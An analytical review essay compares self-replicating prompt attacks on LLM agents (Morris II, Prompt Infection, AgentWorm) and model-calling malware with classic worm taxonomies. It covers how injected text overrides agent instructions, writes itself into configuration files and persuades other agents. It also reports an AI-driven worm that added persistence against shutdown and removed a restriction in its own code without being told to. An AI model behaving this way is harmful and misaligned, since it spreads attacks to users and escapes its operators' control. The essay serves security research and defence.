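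Cohen and colleagues ran these tests on software they had built for the purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible and does not suggest that one has spread through public email. It adds that "zero-click", the usual description of the attack, means only that the victim does not have to click on anything. The attack still depends on software that automatically stores the hostile email, retrieves it later and feeds it to the model. A later version of the Morris II paper, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, renames the worm RAGworm after the retrieval method.

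### Prompt Infection

In *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), the hostile text spreads between agents that work together inside one application. One agent might read a document and pass its findings to a second that searches a database, which passes them to a third that writes code. Only the first agent sees material from outside, so an attacker who wants to reach the others must get the first agent to pass the attack along.

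Lee and Tiwari's prompt has four components. One overrides the agent's original instructions, another copies the prompt to the next agent, and the payload assigns agents tasks according to their tools. The fourth is a shared note that each agent can add information to. In a data theft, the database agent adds private records to the note and the coding agent sends them to the attacker. For scams and misleading content, the last agent leaves out the copying step, so the user sees the harmful message without the prompt behind it.

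To find out what self-copying contributed, they compared this with an attack in which the first agent only passed an order to the second. When every agent could read the full message history and the aim was a scam, a malicious link or misleading content, the self-copying version usually succeeded more often. Its success rate was about 14% higher with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 209% higher with the weaker GPT-3.5. For data theft in longer chains, the version without copying did about 8% better on average, probably because agents that have to reproduce the whole prompt make more mistakes in the rest of the task. When agents could read only part of the history, the version without copying had difficulty getting beyond two agents.

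Copying therefore had a drawback as well as a benefit. Lee and Tiwari list "deformed infection", in which an agent reproduces only part of the prompt, as a type of failure. GPT-4o made this mistake less often than GPT-3.5. Lee and Tiwari conclude that a stronger model is not necessarily safer, because it carries out an attack more accurately once compromised.

They also simulated a small town in which agents met at random and talked in pairs, starting with one infected agent. On average, the prompt reached all 10 agents by turn 4.7, and all 20 in a larger town by turn 6.3. Each agent kept memories of its conversations but could recall only three at a time, selected partly by a language model's ratings of their importance. The prompt included a line meant to get it a high rating. Without that line, GPT-4o rated its importance at 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after about three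 turns.

This is good evidence that persistence can be a distinct component of a self-replicating prompt. The copying instruction was still there, but the agents no longer remembered it long enough to pass it on. Brodt and colleagues' review lists lateral movement but not persistence for Prompt Infection. That classification fits the chain of office agents but not the town, so an attack's number of stages can depend on which version of the experiment is classified.

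### AgentWorm

The agents in these 2024 experiments could do fairly little. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations, whose agents can run commands, edit files and post in group chats. They ran unmodified OpenClaw software, but on an isolated network with a simulated chat channel. The paper appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* cites it under that title.

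Every OpenClaw agent has configuration files that the software adds to its prompt at the start of each session. AgentWorm spreads by getting an agent to write the worm's text into one of these files. The agent then treats the text as part of its standing instructions, so it carries out the payload whenever a session starts and passes the worm on when it talks to other agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of delivering the worm: a link to a web page, a package from OpenClaw's marketplace for add-on skills, and a direct message containing the full text. They combined each with three payloads. One collected information about the host machine, one wasted its computing power, and one fetched further commands from the attacker. They ran every combination 50 times on each of five language models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the worm got into the configuration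 file, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the worm on.

Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 84% for agents running MiniMax-M2.5 to 40% for those running Kimi-K2.5. Skill packages worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links. But the researchers had installed the packages beforehand, so the success rate would probably be lower against an agent that first had to decide whether to install one. In a smaller test on a different platform, Hermes Agent, an adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of trials.

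If a target hesitated, the infected agent wrote its own follow-up messages to persuade it, and could make up to three attempts. For agents running DeepSeek-V3.2, the retries raised the success rate from 54% on the first attempt to 78%. A conventional worm can also retry, but its author has to write any persuasive message in advance.

Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent removed the text from its configuration file. Infected agents ran the payload less reliably. Kimi-K2.5 accepted the worm into its configuration in 65% of trials but ran the payload in only 48%, often because it refused the command after the restart. It still passed the worm on in 55% of trials. Zhang and colleagues call agents that spread the worm without running its payload "asymptomatic carriers".

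Tests of OpenClaw's security settings on four of the models showed the same separation. Blocking or restricting the agents' use of commands reduced payload execution from 71% to zero, but propagation fell only from 76% to 70%, because agents could still edit their configuration files and post messages. Running all of an agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards changes when the session ends, stopped both payload execution and propagation, because both relied on the worm saving itself to the real configuration file, which it could no longer do.

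Zhang and colleagues also estimate how fast the worm could spread. They multiply its success rate by the number of other agents each agent meets in one cycle of interaction, which they assume to be five. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. An outbreak initially grows if this number is above one. The estimate is rough because it depends on the assumed five contacts. It could also be too low, since the success rate leaves out asymptomatic carriers, which spread the worm too. However, Zhang and colleagues accept that the worm would spread more slowly in real chat channels, which have other traffic and people who might notice a strange request.

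### Copies that lose their meaning

When a conventional worm spreads, the computer copies its code exactly, but a self-replicating prompt often depends on a language model to reproduce its text, and the model can change the wording.

Zhang and colleagues followed AgentWorm through chains of up to five infections, with 30 chains for each delivery method. Chains averaged 4.8 infections when the worm spread through skill packages and 4.1 when it spread through web links. In both cases the worm's text sat in a file or on a web page, so each new victim received the same version. Chains spread by direct message averaged 3.0 infections, and each step succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 96% for skill packages.

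The direct messages became less convincing as agents rewrote them. An order from a coordinator might turn into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing the configuration file grew vaguer. This happened even though the worm had the infected agent check the victim's copy word by word. Zhang and colleagues regard the loss of meaning as a natural limit on this form of the worm. They also point out that varied wording makes it harder for defenders to find copies by searching for fixed text.

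Morris II kept copying itself accurately for longer than AgentWorm, with more than 90% of copies still exact at the eleventh step. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues gave the model the hostile email each time, whereas AgentWorm had to get another agent to change its settings. Both show that copying can fail gradually, so an analyst cannot assume that all copies are identical, as an analyst could with Slammer.

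### How well the parts fit

The table below sorts the three attacks by the functions used earlier for Code Red I, Slammer and Conficker.

| Function | Morris II | Prompt Infection | AgentWorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | None; the user chooses the recipient | None; the application or a chance meeting determines the next agent | None; the worm goes to whoever shares a chat channel |
| Carrier | Text of an email | Message from one agent to another | Chat message with the full text, a web link or a recommended skill package |
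| Activation | The assistant retrieves the email for a new draft | The next agent reads the message | The agent edits its configuration file, then loads it at each session |
| Persistence | Copy in the email database | Agents' memories, in the simulated town | Copy in the configuration file |
| Command and control | None | None | Present in one of the three payloads |
| Payload | Instruction to collect private details | Tasks matched to each agent's tools | Information gathering, wasted computing power or new commands |

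Most of the cells are easy to fill in, but target discovery is harder because none of the three attacks searches for victims. They rely on communication that would have happened anyway, much as the Gnuman worm waited for queries on a file-sharing network. The 2003 taxonomy still covers this, with categories for passive worms and for code that travels inside ordinary traffic.

A more serious objection is that several rows describe the same thing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* observes that one piece of text in Morris II can provide entry, persistence, propagation and payload. The email carries the worm, keeps it in place while stored, and contains the harmful instruction. A defender who deletes that email removes all four from that mailbox.

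But Slammer also packed everything into one packet, and Szor still counted finding a target and sending the worm as separate features. A better test of whether functions are separate is whether an attacker can change one and leave the others alone. Cohen and colleagues did so with Morris II. They kept the copying instruction but replaced the theft of private details with a phishing link, advertising for Walmart, or a cowboy persona meant to embarrass the sender. Their detector looks for close similarity between what a model reads and what it writes. They had trained it only on the version that stole data, but it worked almost equally well on the other three. It resembles older devices that slowed worms by restricting bursts of connections, regardless of what the worms carried, though Cohen and colleagues had not tested it against attackers trying to evade it.

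In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) make a similar claim about prompt injection in general. They classify attacks by how they arrive, what form they take and how they spread or persist, and call these "orthogonal dimensions", meaning that each can vary without the others. They illustrate the scheme with examples but don't test whether the dimensions are independent. They work for Preamble, which sells protection against such attacks.

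AgentWorm provides a better test, because Zhang and colleagues tried every payload with every delivery method. Their figures don't quite support their conclusion of "strict payload independence". Across all models and delivery methods, the success rate was 69% for the payload that gathered information, 62% for the one that wasted computing power and 57% for the one that fetched new commands. The gap was much larger in some cases. When the worm reached GLM-5 by direct message, the information-gathering payload succeeded in 62% of trials and the command-fetching payload in only 16%.

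Some gap is expected because a trial counts as a success only if the payload runs. But attacks on GLM-5 usually failed at the first step, when the model had to decide whether to change its configuration file, so much of the gap probably arose before any payload could run. This is probably because the model reads the whole message, including the payload, when it decides what to do. A server that Slammer attacked could not reject the worm because of what it carried. A more alarming payload can make a self-replicating prompt spread less well, so an attacker who wants it to spread widely has a reason to make the payload look harmless.

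The parts are thus less independent than in conventional worms, but they remain recognisable, and defenders can still act on them separately. The attacker's place in the taxonomy has also hardly changed. In all three experiments, a person outside the system wrote the text and decided what harm it should do. Even AgentWorm's infected agents, which composed some of their own messages, did so to spread somebody else's instructions. One threat matrix from 2026 treats the agent itself as the adversary and arranges a rogue agent's possible tactics in the same way as ATT&CK. Experiments with self-replicating prompts offer little support for treating the agent as the adversary, because the agents in them are the victims.

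## The view that a language model is one more module inside ordinary malware

Attackers also use language models. Many security practitioners think this has made some steps of an attack faster or easier without changing how the steps fit together. If so, an analyst can describe malware that calls a language model in the same terms as Slammer or Conficker, and note which part the model supplies.

Attackers mostly use models as other programmers do, for research and for help with code. Lindsay Kaye, who works on threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) that AI makes malware developers' jobs easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who had planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google's analysts are highly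 confident that the criminals found the flaw with a model's help, but the exploit was an ordinary script. Programs written this way don't need a new category, because the model is used only before the attack begins.

Model-calling malware sends requests to a model while it runs and acts on the answers. The first known examples date from 2025.

### Four cases from 2025

PROMPTSTEAL is malware that collects documents and system information from the machine it runs on. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it against Ukraine in June 2025. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported the same program in July under the name LAMEHUG. The malware poses as an image generator. While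 the victim uses it, it contacts Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, and gets Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write Windows commands. It runs the commands unchecked and sends the results to the attackers' server.

The model has little to decide because the attackers' requests already specify what information to gather, which folders to search and where to put the copies. The model turns these requests into working commands, which a competent programmer could have written in advance.

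PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in early June 2025, uses a language model to disguise itself. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and it requests new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini to try to avoid detection by antivirus software. One variant uses Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. Google considers PROMPTFLUX experimental. Its author had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new, and the malware could not yet compromise a device or network.

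PROMPTFLUX is also the only one of the four that tries to spread. It copies itself to removable drives and shared network folders, as Conficker did from variant B onward, and nothing in Google's description suggests that Gemini chooses the destinations. But in the hourly variant, copying also depends on the model, because each new version it writes has to retain the decoy installer, the access key for Gemini and the instructions for the next rewrite. If the model left one of these out, that copy might never produce a working successor, and self-replicating prompts can fail in much the same way.

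QUIETVAULT steals access tokens for GitHub and for NPM, a registry of JavaScript packages. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it among the malware families already seen in operations. Ordinary code takes the tokens and uploads them to a public page on GitHub. The malware also uses AI command-line tools found on the victim's machine to search for other secrets. Google does not name a model, presumably because the model depends on which tools the victim has installed.

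PromptLock turned out to be the least threatening example, despite causing the most alarm. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment. It used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts that listed the victim's files, inspected them, stole some and encrypted them. The samples came from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

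Researchers at New York University's engineering school then came forward. They had uploaded their own prototype to the site, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* names the doctoral candidate Md Raz as one of the prototype's creators and says they built it to show that language models could carry out complete attacks autonomously. ESET updated its announcement on 3 September but still calls the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

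The table below separates what the model does from what the author's fixed code does. "None reported" means only that the published descriptions do not mention the function.

| | PROMPTSTEAL | PROMPTFLUX | QUIETVAULT | PromptLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in real attacks | Yes | No, experimental | Yes | No, university prototype |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face | Gemini, through Google's interface | Whatever AI tools the victim has | gpt-oss-20b, run locally |
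| Propagation | None reported | Fixed code copies the program to drives and shared folders | None reported | None reported |
| Persistence | None reported | Fixed code saves the program where it will run at start-up | None reported | None reported |
| Command and control | Fixed code contacts the attackers' server | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Disguise | Fixed code imitates an image generator | **Model** rewrites the program | None reported | **Model** writes different scripts each time |
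| Payload | **Model** writes the collection commands; fixed code runs them | Only a decoy installer reported | Fixed code steals tokens; **model** looks for other secrets | **Model** writes the scripts for theft and encryption; fixed code runs them |

In the three programs that came from attackers, the model performs at most one of the malware's functions. In QUIETVAULT it performs only part of one, because ordinary code steals the tokens that were the main target. The disguise row is added to the usual four-part division because none of the four parts covers what the model does in PROMPTFLUX. That function would fall under Stealth in ATT&CK.

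PromptLock gives the model more to do. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*, it analyses the victim's files, determines which data to target and writes a personalised ransom note. The table understates the model's role because all of this comes under payload, a single category that can contain several decisions, some of which the model makes only during the attack. But the researchers set out to show how much a model could do, so PromptLock is poor evidence of what criminals were doing in 2025.

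### How good the 2025 samples were

Sceptics thought the malware was weak as well as conventional. O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, interviewed several of them after Google's report. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, called the discoveries "pretty minor". He pointed out, citing the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, that PROMPTFLUX has no method of its own for evading antivirus software and relies on Gemini to supply one, which Gemini can't do. Gee wanted companies to worry instead about intruders who phone a help desk and ask for a new password, because such attacks still shut down large firms for months.

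David Sancho of Trend Micro considered the samples no harder to detect than other malware, and thought they might even be easier, because a connection to Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody uses it. Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4 noted that more than a third of leading scanners recognised PromptLock and more than half recognised QUIETVAULT. But many scanners may have missed both, so these figures are less reassuring than he suggests.

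John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, agreed that most of the malware was experimental but called it "a step forward from hypothetical" and expected it to become practical before long. Rik Ferguson of Forescout thought the important change was that AI was now operating during the attack itself. Two of the families had been in real use, one by a government-backed group, so not all of them were experiments.

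Hutchins's objection to PROMPTFLUX may not last, because it depends on how good the model is. The malware requests the latest stable release of the Gemini model it uses, so its rewriting could improve without further work by its author. But a later release could also refuse more often, and Google says it has strengthened Gemini against this kind of request.

The two sides disagree mainly about how soon such malware will matter. Neither claims the malware has a new structure. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the group had not seen experimental AI techniques produce "revolutionary paradigm shifts in the threat landscape".

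### Malware families reported in 2026

HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025 and described in that February edition, still fits the one-slot pattern. Its fixed code requests a short program from Gemini, and that program downloads and starts another piece of malware, so the model writes the link between two parts that people supplied. Hybris also fetched modules while it was running, but its creators had already written them. The May edition describes HONESTCUE differently, as requesting help with disguising code, but the February account is much more detailed. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks HONESTCUE is probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group.

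PROMPTSPY is harder to classify. It is Android malware that gives its operators remote access to the phone. ESET (2026), which discovered it, says it uses Gemini only for persistence. Android lets users pin an app so that it is harder to close, but the steps vary between phones. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returns a gesture for the malware to perform. ESET says that generative AI accounts for a relatively minor part of the code and that the model and prompt cannot be changed. Ordinary code records the screen, captures lock-screen data and prevents the victim from uninstalling the program.

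Google Threat Intelligence Group later came to a different view of PROMPTSPY's design. Because the main prompt is fixed but a separate routine adds the goal, Google's analysts think the author probably meant the same component to carry out other tasks on the phone. That would let the model fill several slots, though pinning the app is the only use that ESET describes. The component already has the structure of a small AI agent, with a model in a loop and the phone's screen as its tool. ESET had not found PROMPTSPY on any of its customers' devices and suggested that it too might be a proof of concept.

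CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program, gives the model a more important job, which is choosing what the malware does next. The security firm Cisco Talos disclosed it in September 2026, and Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes how it works. The program contacts four models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and each chooses an action from a fixed menu: stealing data, injecting code or establishing persistence. The program carries out the action with the most votes and breaks ties using a fixed order of preference that begins with DeepSeek.

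In most malware with a control channel, a person sends the orders. In CLOSEDQUORUM, models send them, so the attacker needs neither an operator nor their own command server. The view that a model is just another module fits less well here, because the models determine when the other modules run. They can still choose only from the options the author gave them, and the author chose the targets, which are passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. CLOSEDQUORUM is much more limited than a worm whose spread is planned throughout by a model, and Talos calls it an early and limited example. Talos researchers confirmed from the code that the voting works as designed, but their copy had dummy access keys, so they never saw it run against a live target.

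None of these families clearly uses a model for several parts of an attack, but attackers have given models more to do by running AI agents on servers and directing them at victims from there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports one case from the second quarter of the year. An attacker took over an organisation's cloud account and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a password-stealing campaign in under six hours. The agent managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they arose. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

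In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By November, its researchers had linked activity against French websites to exploit_agent, a framework that analysed and exploited vulnerabilities without a human in the loop, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

Hultquist's comment on the November findings is close to the practitioners' original view. He says attackers still mostly target known, unpatched flaws, but with much greater speed and scale. He may be right about the structure of attacks, but speed alone can matter a great deal. Code Red I, for example, would have spread far faster with a better scanner and no other change.

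### Revoking access to the model

Malware that calls a model through a provider's interface has a weakness that Slammer did not have, because the provider can close the account. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google disabled the assets associated with the PROMPTFLUX malware and used what it learned to improve both Gemini and the classifiers that screen requests for misuse.

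Sancho concluded that calling a model was a weak strategy for malware authors. He told O'Flaherty that new infections were already ineffective because Google had disabled the keys, and that the same thing would happen again. But he was assuming that all the samples used Gemini. Google's own list shows that PROMPTSTEAL used a Qwen model through Hugging Face, and ESET had found that PromptLock ran an OpenAI model locally, so Google could not switch off either model.

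Providers can make all of these programs less useful by revoking access to the model, but they can disable only some of them, because the effect also depends on which slot the model fills. Without the model, PROMPTSTEAL would have no commands to run. QUIETVAULT would still steal GitHub and NPM tokens, and PROMPTFLUX could presumably still copy itself to other drives, though the copies would stop changing. PROMPTSPY might be easier to close, but its operators would keep their remote access.

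Malware can also use a provider's interface as a control channel without using a model. Decipher's *Google* (2025) describes SesameOp, a program that Microsoft's researchers found in July 2025, which used an OpenAI service to store and relay commands. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated, and the API key linked to the attack no longer works. Disabling the key is much like shutting down the website from which Babylonia collected its updates.

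Attackers have several ways around revocation, and some resemble what botnet operators did when defenders took down their servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys through its control channel, so closing one account may not cut it off for long. CLOSEDQUORUM has four providers, and TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it can continue if one is unavailable. Google's analysts have also seen groups linked to China try to automate account registration or pool many accounts behind a single relay.

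Other attackers use someone else's access. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen keys for AI services. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but this also interrupts its rightful owner, who may already have paid for the attacker's requests. QUIETVAULT needs no key because it uses tools that the victim has already set up. To block the malware, the provider would have to distinguish its requests from the victim's own, which come from the same machine.

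If attackers run an open-weight model on hardware they control, no provider can revoke their access. PromptLock worked this way, but a program that needs a local model only works where there is enough computing power to run one. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *גוגל* that a Chinese espionage group got this power by breaking into organisations' cloud accounts and installing open models there. The victims paid for the computing, and no commercial provider could monitor the requests. For attackers without such access, Help Net Security quotes Google as saying that the cost of premium models and powerful hardware is still one of the main barriers.

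## The view that an AI-driven worm changes how malware spreads but still has an author

Hardware costs matter less when malware can run its model on its victims' machines. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues described a prototype worm designed to do this. It runs an open-weight model on infected computers that have graphics processors, and infected devices too weak to run a model send their queries to those computers. The model works out how to break into each new machine, which is a much bigger task than writing a few commands for PROMPTSTEAL.

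People who hold the third view agree that this changes how malware spreads, but they point out that such a worm still has an author, even if it needs no operator. Slammer had no operator either, but its author had decided everything it would do by the time it was released, whereas an AI-driven worm's author leaves many of those decisions to the model.

### How the worm finds a way in

Slammer carried one exploit, which worked only on machines with one particular flaw. The Toronto worm uses a model to work out an attack for each machine it finds on the network. The model examines the machine, forms a hypothesis about its weakness and tries an attack. If that fails, the model uses the result to choose another.

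Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University and had no part in the research, says in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026) that the model mainly does the reasoning. It interprets what the worm has found, suggests a strategy, picks the next tool and adjusts when something goes wrong, but it does not discover new flaws. The worm relies on flaws that are already public and on owners' mistakes, such as reusing passwords.

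The model, released in 2025, is small by current standards and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Guan and colleagues did not retrain it, and they have withheld its name to avoid helping anyone build a similar worm. Much of the worm is ordinary code that guides the model through the attack and gives it ready-made tools for routine work. A model left to direct the attack itself failed quickly, so the prototype reflects a good deal of human engineering as well as the model's abilities.

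Copies of the worm share the passwords they find and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time. These functions would fall under communications and intelligence in the 2001 list by Nazario and colleagues, but the copies receive no orders from outside.

The use of stolen computing power is harder to classify. Earlier worms also used their victims' processors, for instance to enter a code-breaking contest, but they did so after spreading. The Toronto worm needs the processors to spread, because a copy that cannot reach a model cannot plan an attack. None of the older schemes has a category for this, presumably because a conventional worm needs so little computing power.

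### From 33 machines to 20

The test network had 33 virtual machines, isolated from the Internet. Twenty-five ran Linux, including five that stood in for computers with GPUs. Four ran Windows, and the other four imitated devices such as a printer and a camera. Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. They started each run with one copy of the worm and gave it no information about the network in advance. Because the worm could change its own code, they inspected the machines directly instead of relying only on its logs.

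Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* gives the averages per run, from which the percentages below follow.

| Stage | Average per run | Share of previous stage | Share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in the network | 33 | | 100% |
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% | 95% |
| Worm gained elevated access | 23.1 | 74% | 70% |
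| Worm launched a copy of itself | 20.4 | 88% | 62% |

The worm thus copied itself to about 62% of the network in a week, the figure Live Science also reports. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that number is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which leaves out machines whose weakness the worm never identified. The worm broke into 70% of the whole network.

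Most failed attempts failed at the break-in. The worm was good at finding a machine's vulnerabilities and, once inside, usually managed to install a copy. In early tests the model made frequent errors when it tried to set up a copy unaided, so the authors wrote tools for the job and left the model to handle whatever the tools couldn't. These tools contributed a lot to the worm's success at installing copies, so the 88% reflects the model and the tools together.

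### Why a worm that often fails can still spread

These averages describe the worm's results after a week in which it could attack the same machine repeatedly. Single attempts were much less reliable. Guan and colleagues report that 44% of attempts to gain elevated access succeeded, and that most failures came from errors in the attack code, not from poor strategy choices. They call this code a "payload", as security researchers often do, but in a worm taxonomy it belongs under propagation.

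Even 44% may be a little high. The paper describes it as the success rate over all attempts, but its results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Most likely, the 44% covers only attempts in which the worm had correctly identified the weakness. It did so in 82% of attempts, and 44% of 82% is 36%, close to the 34% overall.

A worm can afford to fail often because a failed attempt usually costs it only time. Suppose every attempt on a machine has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

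1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.44, the chance of at least one success is 69% after two attempts, 82% after three and 94% after five. As the worm spreads, more copies can make attempts. Each copy reasons about the machine from scratch, so it may try an approach that the last one missed. It may also have a password that another copy has just found, and the worm could not enter some of the test machines without one.

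The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because machines differed greatly in difficulty. The worm got into one machine on the first attempt in all 15 runs. It got into two others only once each, after 49 and 54 attempts. At roughly a 2% chance per attempt, it would need about 35 attempts for an even chance of getting in. Extra copies make up for careless mistakes and bad luck, but they help much less where the model lacks the necessary skill. This may be why the worm's growth slowed later in the runs, when mostly difficult machines remained.

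The researchers learned partly by accident how well the worm recovers from losses. In one run, which they left out of their results, they mistakenly included the network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster than usual. The researchers then shut the copies down but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network a second time.

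The worm took about five days to reach half of a small network because each machine required hundreds of calls to the model. Code Red I spread through a vastly larger population in about half a day. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the slower pace gives defenders more time to respond, but they expect such worms to spread faster as models and hardware improve.

### The separate test of stolen computing power

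The main experiment did not test whether the worm could keep itself going on stolen processors. With 15 runs and only 30 GPUs, the researchers could not give every test network its own GPUs. A shared pool outside the networks answered all the worm's queries. The five "GPU machines" had no GPUs attached, so taking one over gave the worm another copy but no computing power.

A separate experiment tested this ability on machines with real GPUs. The worm started with administrator access and had to install a working model as well as a copy of itself. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When it could rely on a model elsewhere, it succeeded in 30 of the 32.

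Both abilities exist, but Guan and colleagues have not shown a worm that starts on one machine and gets all its computing power from later victims. They argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines infected, since the worm is designed to fall back on models it already has. They concede that the pool may have made the spread look faster. A worm with only one GPU could have many copies waiting for answers.

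### What the model decided and what the authors fixed

The prototype fits the usual functions reasonably well, but within propagation the authors and the model share the work.

| Function | Fixed by the authors | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | Search the local network; leave certain addresses alone | Which machine to attack, and what its weakness might be |
| Carrier and activation | Tools for transferring and starting a copy | How to break in; how to repair a copy that fails to start |
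| Persistence | None | Added in two runs, without instructions |
| Command and control | Copies share findings and computing power; no outside operator | None reported |
| Payload | None | None reported |

Most importantly, the authors set the worm's aim, which was to take over as many machines as possible. They also built the test network and chose its weaknesses. They gave the worm no code for stealing documents, encrypting files or doing any other damage, so its payload cell is empty, like Slammer's. An attacker who wanted it to do such damage would have to add that code or give the model a different aim.

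Within those limits, the model did work that programmers had to do themselves for earlier worms, such as Slapper and Hybris. The Toronto worm could read instructions about a new flaw and adapt them to the target machine. On three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers had put the relevant documents where the worm could find them, so the result is stronger evidence that it can use such information than that it can find it unaided.

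Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no persistence mechanism, meaning no way to survive a shutdown. In two runs it still arranged for a copy to restart if someone stopped it. They think the model inferred this from its general task of keeping a copy running. The worm also removed a restriction they had written into its code several times, but the containment outside its reach held throughout.

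An analyst who read the worm's code would therefore not learn everything it might do. An empty persistence cell would have described every copy of Slammer, but for this worm it shows only that the authors wrote no persistence mechanism, and individual copies may add one. Copies rarely added behavior, though, and every addition helped with the task the authors had set. Nothing in the published results suggests that the worm took up a purpose of its own.

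### Papernot's position

Nicolas Papernot, who led the research, distinguishes the worm's decisions from its author's in an AFP interview that The Standard published in October 2026. He says an agent can replicate by itself once somebody has launched it, as his team showed, "but it is launched by a human". His main concern in the interview is that an AI-driven worm can tailor its attack to each device, which lets attackers go after machines that no human intruder would have bothered with, such as a neglected laptop or a computer in a coffee shop.

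In Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*, he argues that hackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because they had limited time and computing resources, but that the cost would fall to nearly zero after the launch of an AI-driven worm. This is a fair contrast with human intruders, though less so with older worms. Code Red I attacked any vulnerable server it found, valuable or not, and each new infection cost its author nothing. The Toronto worm also attacks machines regardless of their value, but it searches for a way into each particular machine, which used to take a person's time.

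Papernot's claim about the launch is true of his own worm, but it does not follow that every future worm will need somebody to launch it. He also recommends that developers keep new models disconnected from the Internet until they better understand how the models behave. This suggests that he doesn't think human attackers are the only danger, since the precaution would make little sense if the only risk were a criminal with a copy of an open-weight model.

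*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much more economic damage data-destroying worms would do if AI helped more people build them. Its model also starts with people, and has three parts: how willing various attackers are to release a worm, how capable they are of building one, and how much damage it would do. Willingness and capability both describe the human attacker, much like the attacker category in the 2003 taxonomy.

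Halstead and Righetti think a lack of capability currently holds most attackers back. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have been behind the recent major attacks. They see the bottleneck as the "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control without any action by the user. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most damaging worms of 2017, both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits, the model implies roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in additional expected damage from the first major worm attack. The estimate is very uncertain and draws on a survey with only 17 to 21 respondents per round.

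The Toronto worm suggests a way around this bottleneck. It used many ordinary weaknesses, each present on only a few machines, instead of an exploit that works almost everywhere. This made it slower, however, and a slow worm may be a poor substitute for such an exploit if the attacker wants to hit thousands of companies before any can react. With either approach, somebody has to want the attack. Halstead and Righetti's model would need a different first term for a worm that no person had decided to release.

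### An evolution of known risks

Several security practitioners think the worm is less novel than its creators suggest. Trevor Horwitz, head of information security at TrustNet, tells TechTarget that he sees AI worms as a development of problems security teams already know, including automated malware, poorly divided networks and weak control over who can log in to what, rather than a new category of risk. He expects attackers to use AI mostly to improve separate steps, such as choosing an exploit or writing phishing messages, before anyone releases a complete worm of this kind.

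Martin Reynolds of the software company Harness likewise plays down the worm itself. He thinks the important development is that attacks in general are becoming more autonomous, while the weaknesses they exploit stay much the same. Cheek (2026) makes a similar point in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*: "The AI worm isn't a breakthrough. It's a confirmation."

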